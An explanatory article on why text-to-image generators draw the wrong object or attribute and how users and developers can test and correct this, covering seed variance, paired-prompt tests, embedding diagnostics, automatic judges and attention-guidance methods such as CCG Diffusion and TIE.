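A user trying to predict what a generator will draw for "bats flying above a baseball stadium" will learn more from the generator's own pictures, if there are enough of them, than from a dictionary. A dictionary lists the animal and the club as meanings of "bat", but it doesn't show which one a particular generator draws by default or whether "baseball" will change that.

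### Why one picture proves little

The seed sets the starting noise, and some starting noises suit a prompt better than others. According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), some produce pictures that match the prompt even under weak guidance, while others drift away from it under strong guidance. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) notes that missing and misplaced objects are typical results of a bad seed. *Naïve PAINE* (2026) treats the prompt as setting the average and spread of its pictures' scores, and the noise as setting where one picture falls in that range, so a poor prompt can produce a good picture by luck.

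Averaging over many prompts can hide differences between seeds. *VisualPrompter* (2025) reports results for two generators that barely changed between five seeds, but those results are averages over more than a thousand prompts, so lucky and unlucky pictures mostly cancelled out. The pictures a user gets from a single prompt can still vary with the seed.

Suppose a prompt produces the wrong object in either 10% or 30% of pictures, and the user wants to know which. If the true rate is p, the chance of exactly k failures in n pictures is

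P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The user can set a cutoff and conclude that the rate is 30% if the number of failures reaches it.

| Pictures | Cutoff | Wrong conclusion if the rate is 10% | Wrong conclusion if the rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 failure | 10% | 70% |
| 10 | 2 failures | 26% | 15% |
| 20 | 4 failures | 13% | 11% |
| 40 | 8 failures | 4% | 6% |

So it takes about 40 pictures to keep both risks near 5%. Comparing two prompts takes more, because the user knows neither rate in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 10% and 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, the user needs about 62 pictures from each prompt. Some researchers generate about this many. For example, *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) used 50 seeds for each of 20 prompts.

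### The paired-prompt test

A failure rate doesn't show which word caused the failures. A paired-prompt test changes one contextual word that shouldn't matter and checks whether the doubtful object changes. Kaplan and colleagues used such pairs on Nano Banana, but the test works on any generator:

1. Write the prompt and a version with one word replaced, such as "baseball stadium" and "football stadium".
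2. Decide in advance what counts as a failure, here any picture without flying animals.
3. Generate both versions from the same list of seeds, if the system allows it.
4. Compare the results seed by seed.

Using the same seeds removes some random variation. Similar prompts that start from the same noise tend to produce pictures with similar poses, colours and composition, according to *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025).

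In a hypothetical test with 40 seeds, both prompts produce animals with 26 seeds, and neither does with three. Only the football prompt produces animals with ten seeds, and only the baseball prompt does with one. The 29 seeds with matching results don't help show whether the prompts differ. If the word had no effect, the other 11 should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. "Baseball" is therefore very likely affecting the bats.

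If both versions usually produce wooden bats, the cause is something they share, such as the generator's default meaning of "bats". A third prompt, "owls flying above a baseball stadium", tests whether the generator adds wooden bats as part of the expected scene, even without the word "bats".

The test doesn't show which component is responsible. It is also less reliable in a product that rewrites prompts.

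### Diagnosis before the image exists

Generating dozens of pictures for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so a developer might want to spot risky prompts from the text encoder's output alone. Wu and Summa (2026) tested this approach in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix* with 216 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair described the same object and setting, but one gave the object a common attribute and the other a rare one, such as a red pizza and a blue pizza.

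They measured how far the embedding of a prompt departs from what its parts would predict. They encoded the attribute, the object and the setting separately, and a small model combined the three into a prediction ĥ. If h is the actual embedding of the full prompt, the departure is

R = |h − ĥ| / |h|

Suppose the prediction for the blue pizza is (2, 2) and the actual embedding is (1.2, 2.6). The difference has a length of 1 and the embedding a length of 2.86, so R is 0.35. If the prediction for the red pizza is (2.1, 2) and the actual embedding is (2.1, 1.9), R is only 0.04.

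A score based on R separated rare prompts from common ones almost perfectly for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and the T5 encoder of Stable Diffusion 3. But the researchers had chosen the prompts for being rare or common, and a measure of frequency alone ranked a rare prompt above a common one in 79% of comparisons.

Predicting that a prompt will fail is harder than recognizing that it is rare. Among the rare prompts, higher scores went with more missing attributes (a correlation of 0.68). The score also ranked failures above successes in 89% of comparisons. But that figure appears to come from a combined score that includes attention measurements taken during generation, so it may overstate how well a developer could predict failures beforehand.

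### Why the diagnosis didn't provide the repair

If unusual embeddings accompany failures, making the embeddings more ordinary might prevent the failures. Wu and Summa trained small add-on networks to do this. The networks reduced R, but the pictures didn't improve.

The researchers measured success as the share of pixels in the object's region that had the requested colour. On six prompts with five seeds each, changing the image model's attention raised this share by 0.027, while repairing the embeddings, where the problem was easiest to detect, lowered it by 0.068.

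They found a similar mismatch inside the U-Net. Attention differed most clearly between common and rare prompts in the deepest part of the shrinking half, but strengthening attention to the colour word helped most on average in the expanding half. Even there, the benefit was tiny (0.006 for SDXL and 0.008 for Stable Diffusion 1.5) and wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of places tested. In a separate check on SDXL, the background shifted towards the requested colour as much as the object did, so the change may have tinted the whole picture.

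The repair may have failed because R measures something the image model doesn't use. An embedding can become easier to predict from its parts and still convey "blue" less clearly. Wu and Summa leave open the possibility that repairing embeddings can work, citing WiCLP, an earlier method that improved pictures by training the embeddings for how the image model uses them. Patching also succeeded on the zebra crossing, where the faulty embedding was the right thing to replace.

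Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, found an early sign that was more useful for repair. In CLIP-based generators, things named late in a prompt are more likely to go missing. The researchers measured how evenly a token's embedding c spreads its size over its d numbers:

pⱼ = |cⱼ| / Σ|cₖ|, H = −(1 / log d) Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

The token's entropy, H, is 1 if all the numbers are equal and 0 if all but one are zero. It was higher for words that came later and for things the generator failed to draw.

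Embeddings with high entropy also pointed more in the average direction of all CLIP embeddings. When the researchers turned embeddings towards that direction, the share of things missing from the pictures rose from 27.3% to 35.7%. Turning them away lowered it to 22.3%, while random turns of the same size made almost no difference. This is better evidence for a repair than a correlation would be, because changing the embeddings' direction changed the pictures.

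Other methods predict the quality of one picture instead of the risk of a prompt. *Naïve PAINE* estimates how much people will like a picture from the encoded prompt and the starting noise, so a program can discard weak starting noise before generating anything. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) predicts quality from attention in the first steps of generation. Both can save time, but a developer can't tell from a low score which word caused the problem.

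### How far to trust an automatic judge

Inspecting 40 pictures per prompt by hand is tedious, so most studies use an automatic judge. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) compared several judges with human answers to 5,924 yes-or-no questions about pictures. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Doubao 1.8 each agreed with people on about 85% of the questions, and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B agreed on 80%. The 85% figure is a reasonable general estimate for strong judges, but it may differ for ordinary prompts because the pictures came from tasks with several reference images.

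How closely a judge agrees with people depends on the question. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), agreement reached 98% on whether a picture showed the right subject. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 91% agreement on whether an unwanted thing was absent, but a correlation of only 0.71 between the judge's and people's ratings of how well the whole picture matched its prompt. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found correlations of 0.57 to 0.70, about as well as people agreed with each other, though its judge was too lenient about unreadable text and other visible flaws.

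The choice of judge matters too. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four open models with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The best model scored 0.81 and the worst 0.47. This correction is important when failures are rare, as they were in the homonym test.

A judge that is right about 85% of good pictures and 85% of bad ones can still distort a failure rate. If the true rate is 10%, the measured rate will be 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22%. If the true rate is 30%, the measured rate will be 36%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 14, and telling the two rates apart takes about 110 pictures instead of 40.

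Generating more pictures can't correct a bias shared by the models that judge them. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), one model picked the best of 16 pictures and a similar model judged the choice. The judge accepted many wrong pictures that people rejected, and a judge from a different model family made the same kind of mistake. When a model selects a wrong picture, similar models are likely to accept it too. Checking a sample by hand is therefore most important when a program has already selected the pictures.

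### Where a control can act

Once a user or developer knows what is going wrong, they can intervene at several points.

| Place | Example | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Swimming pool" instead of "pool" | A prompt | A rewriter may change the words again |
| Encoding | A different embedding for "pool" | Access to the text encoder's output | Someone has to supply the right meaning |
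| Attention | A stronger link between "blue" and one object | Access to the image model as it runs | Slower generation |
| Layout | A box or sketch for each object | A system that accepts boxes or pictures | Awkward for objects that touch |
| Finished picture | Redrawing only the table | An editing tool | The change may spread to other objects |

### The origins of attention guidance

Attention guidance changes the unfinished picture so that each word influences the right region. At a given step, the program records an attention map for each important word, showing how strongly each region attends to it. It then calculates a loss L, which is large when the maps look wrong, and adjusts the unfinished picture x:

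x̃ = x − η∇L

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The model's parameters stay the same, so nobody has to retrain it.

Chefer and colleagues introduced this approach in Attend-and-Excite (2023) to stop generators from leaving out objects. Their loss depends on the most neglected noun:

L = max over the nouns of (1 − the noun's highest attention)

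For "a cat and a dog", suppose the highest attention value is 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". The loss is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the next adjustment increases the attention for "dog". This makes both animals more likely to appear, but it doesn't control which one gets a requested colour.

SynGen (2023), by Rassin and colleagues, aims to match colours and other properties to the right objects. A grammar parser finds which adjective describes which noun. The loss then pulls the attention maps of each pair together and pushes them away from the maps of unrelated words. In "a blue banana and a green vase", the map for "blue" should cover the same area as the map for "banana".

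### CCG Diffusion

Neither method controls where objects go, and neither helps when the grammar allows two interpretations. *CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which assigns each word a category that specifies what it can combine with. "Blue", for example, has the category N/N, which means that it combines with a noun on its right to form a longer noun phrase. The parser can therefore use the categories to link "blue" to "banana".

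The program uses this structure to change both the prompt and the attention. For the banana and the vase, it puts "On the left side, a blue banana. On the right side, a green vase." before the original prompt. It also adds a loss for each word:

loss = −log(share of the word's attention on its assigned side)

The loss is 0.92 if 40% of the attention to "banana" is on the left, and 0.11 if 90% is. For positions such as "on the right of", a second loss compares the centres of the two objects' attention maps and requires a gap of a quarter of the picture. A third loss divides the attention to a counted noun into the requested number of separate regions.

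The table gives scores from T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of the benchmark used in the refiner experiment. Automatic judges produced all the scores, and higher is better.

| Generator and method | Colour | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.379 | 0.115 | 0.446 |
| with Attend-and-Excite | 0.576 | 0.104 | 0.519 |
| with SynGen | 0.715 | 0.120 | 0.449 |
| with CCG Diffusion | 0.742 | 0.305 | 0.537 |
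| SANA | 0.680 | 0.314 | 0.608 |
| with Attend-and-Excite | 0.690 | 0.331 | 0.643 |
| with SynGen | 0.802 | 0.312 | 0.607 |
| with CCG Diffusion | 0.807 | 0.453 | 0.630 |

CCG Diffusion's clearest advantage is in position. On SANA, its lead over SynGen for colours wasn't statistically significant, and Attend-and-Excite scored higher for numbers, where concentrating attention in three places doesn't guarantee three objects in the image.

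When a prompt's grammar is ambiguous, the user chooses the interpretation. In "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", either child could have the telescope. The program fixes the category of "with" to match the choice and rewrites the sentence as "It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at" or "With a telescope, the boy looks at the girl." It also steers the telescope towards its owner's side of the picture.

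On 74 prompts of this kind, GPT-6 Astra judged that the picture showed the chosen interpretation 75.3% of the time for Stable Diffusion and 82.7% for SANA. The unmodified generators scored 63.0% and 64.1%. They produced the same picture for both interpretations, so they could have scored at most 50% if each picture matched only one. GPT-6 Astra must have accepted some pictures for both interpretations, for instance when both children had a telescope, so the absolute scores are somewhat inflated.

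A second judge, Qwen3.8, agreed with GPT-6 Astra on 87.7% of the pictures. Neither model's judgments were compared with people's, so the agreement rate doesn't show how often both were wrong.

### Changing the text or changing the attention

Yamaki and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. The table shows how much each removal lowered the score.

| Part removed | Task | Stable Diffusion (CLIP) | SANA (Gemma) |
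|---|---|---|---|
| Position phrases in the prompt | Colour | 0.021 | 0.065 |
| Attention loss for left and right | Colour | 0.030 | 0.006 (not significant) |
| Stronger attention guidance | Colour | 0.032 | 0.012 |
| Rewritten sentence | Ambiguous grammar | 4.1 points (not significant) | 18.0 points |

Changes to the text helped more with SANA, while attention guidance helped more with Stable Diffusion. The researchers think SANA's text encoder, Gemma, represents instructions and sentence structure well enough for the image model to use them, while Stable Diffusion's encoder, CLIP, loses much of the difference between two sentences with nearly the same words. That fits the earlier evidence on CLIP. But the image models also differ, since Stable Diffusion uses a U-Net and SANA uses a diffusion transformer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

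If a system uses a modern language model as its encoder, rewording the prompt is a good first step for a user. For an older CLIP-based system, a developer may need to change the attention as well.

### What guidance costs

CCG Diffusion has to calculate the adjustments, which increased the average time per picture from 1.77 to 3.90 seconds for Stable Diffusion and from 0.80 to 1.91 seconds for SANA. Parsing the prompt accounts for only 1% to 3% of the total.

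The benefits also don't always carry over to another generator. Hong and colleagues adapted Attend-and-Excite and SynGen to SDXL. The time per picture rose from 9.8 seconds to 62.7 with Attend-and-Excite and 22.4 with SynGen, but the colour score stayed at about 0.594 with either. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SynGen had nearly doubled the colour score. The methods' creators might have adapted them better, but developers should still test guidance on the model they plan to use.

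TIE, the method that Hong and colleagues propose, edits the embeddings once before generation. It strengthens words with high entropy, draws the embeddings of an adjective and its noun together, and pushes unrelated ones apart. For an adjective cᵢ and its noun cⱼ, the new adjective embedding is

(1 − α)cᵢ + αcⱼ

where α is larger if CLIP's first layer has linked the two words only weakly. On SDXL, this raised the colour score from 0.594 to 0.700 and took 11.9 seconds per picture. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which already scored 0.784, it added only 0.010.

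### Guidance at different stages

*CoBind* (Chen, Caldwell and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the type of guidance as the picture develops. It first turns the prompt into a graph that connects each property to its object and each object to the others. During roughly the first 30% of the steps, it guides which objects appear and where. From 30% to 70%, it focuses on attaching each property to its object, and in the last 30% it leaves the image model to add details. It also weakens the guidance for any requirement that the attention maps already meet.

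Proxy prompts rely on the same order, but CoBind has no reliable results yet. The paper includes tables of scores, but also a statement that the exact improvements "will be added after the experiments are completed". CoBind's computational overhead is also uncertain, although calculating adjustments during most of the steps must make generation slower. The researchers expect difficulty with prompts such as "a red dog and a blue dog", because attention to the two dogs can merge.

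### Layout and later editing

Layout control specifies where each object should go in the image. The user can draw boxes, or a language model can plan them from the prompt. Some methods then use an attention loss like the one above, with a box in place of half the picture. This works best for objects that are easy to separate.

The starting noise can also affect the layout. Golden Noise, an earlier method, adjusts the noise to suit the prompt but uses one summary embedding for the whole picture. *Golden RPG* (2026) points out that this embedding can't distinguish a red apple on the left from a blue cup on the right, and adjusts the noise region by region instead.

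A reference picture offers a simpler way to specify layout, like the drawing of the dials in Cazzaniga's clock test.

A user can fix a fault by editing the finished picture, without knowing what caused it. For example, they can replace an unwanted billiard table and keep the swimming pool next to it. But the editing model also reads written instructions, and can misread them in the same ways as the generator. If the same fault appears in many pictures, correcting the prompt or the model takes less work than editing each one.

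### What closed products don't allow

ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana don't let users read or replace embeddings, or see attention maps or the unfinished picture, so users can't apply patching, TIE, CCG Diffusion's guidance or similar methods. Users also can't swap the text encoder or retrain the image model.

Products differ in whether they let users set the seed, guidance strength and negative prompts. Users who can't fix the seed can still run a paired-prompt test, but they need more pictures because the two sets are independent. Users of closed products mainly control the output through wording, reference pictures and editing. Developers who use OpenAI's image tool can also read the revised prompt and choose how much the model plans.

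### "A pool by a table" with words alone

Suppose a user wants a swimming pool beside a piece of furniture and gets a billiard table. If the product shows a revised prompt that mentions billiards, the user needs to make the request more explicit.

Otherwise, the user can get a rough answer by generating 20 to 40 pictures from each of two prompts, "a pool by a table" and "a pool by a chair". If billiard tables appear mainly in the first set, "table" is affecting the result. If they appear in both, this generator probably associates "pool" with billiards by default.

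In either case, a good replacement is "a swimming pool with a garden table beside it". "Swimming" comes before "pool", so it helps even with a left-to-right encoder. "Garden" makes a billiard table less likely. Adding "not a pool table" is riskier because it names the unwanted object. A separate negative prompt could contain "billiards", but putting "pool table" there might also weaken the pool and the table that the user wants.

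The user can then generate a new set of pictures and count again. If billiard tables are still common, a sketch with blue water on one side and a small table on the other gives the system information that doesn't depend on the word "pool". If the user needs only one picture, editing it may be quicker.

### "A pool by a table" with access to the model

A developer can find out where the meaning changes. For an open model such as FLUX.1 Schnell, the steps are:

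1. Generate pictures from the full prompt with 40 fixed seeds and count the billiard tables.
2. Generate pictures from the embedding of "pool" alone, as Kaplan and colleagues did, and then from "table" alone. If either produces a billiard table, the encoder has already mixed in that meaning.
3. Take the embedding of "pool" from "a pool by a chair", where it has the same position, and patch it into the original prompt. If "table" is also affected, take its embedding from "a plant by a table".
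4. Generate the full picture again with the same 40 seeds.

If the billiard tables disappear, the encoding was the cause and the patch is a suitable repair. With a CLIP-based model such as SDXL, the developer may also have to replace the embedding at the end of the prompt.

If "pool" and "table" each produce the right object on their own but the full prompt produces a billiard table, the image model is probably combining them. Attention guidance or boxes can then keep the water and the furniture in different regions, though they slow generation. Guidance is less likely to help if the embedding of "pool" already encodes the billiards sense.

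Before applying the repair automatically, the developer should test it on prompts where billiards is the right meaning, such as "a pool table in a bar". A program that always replaces "pool" with the swimming version would break those prompts. It has to use the rest of the sentence to determine which meaning the user intended.
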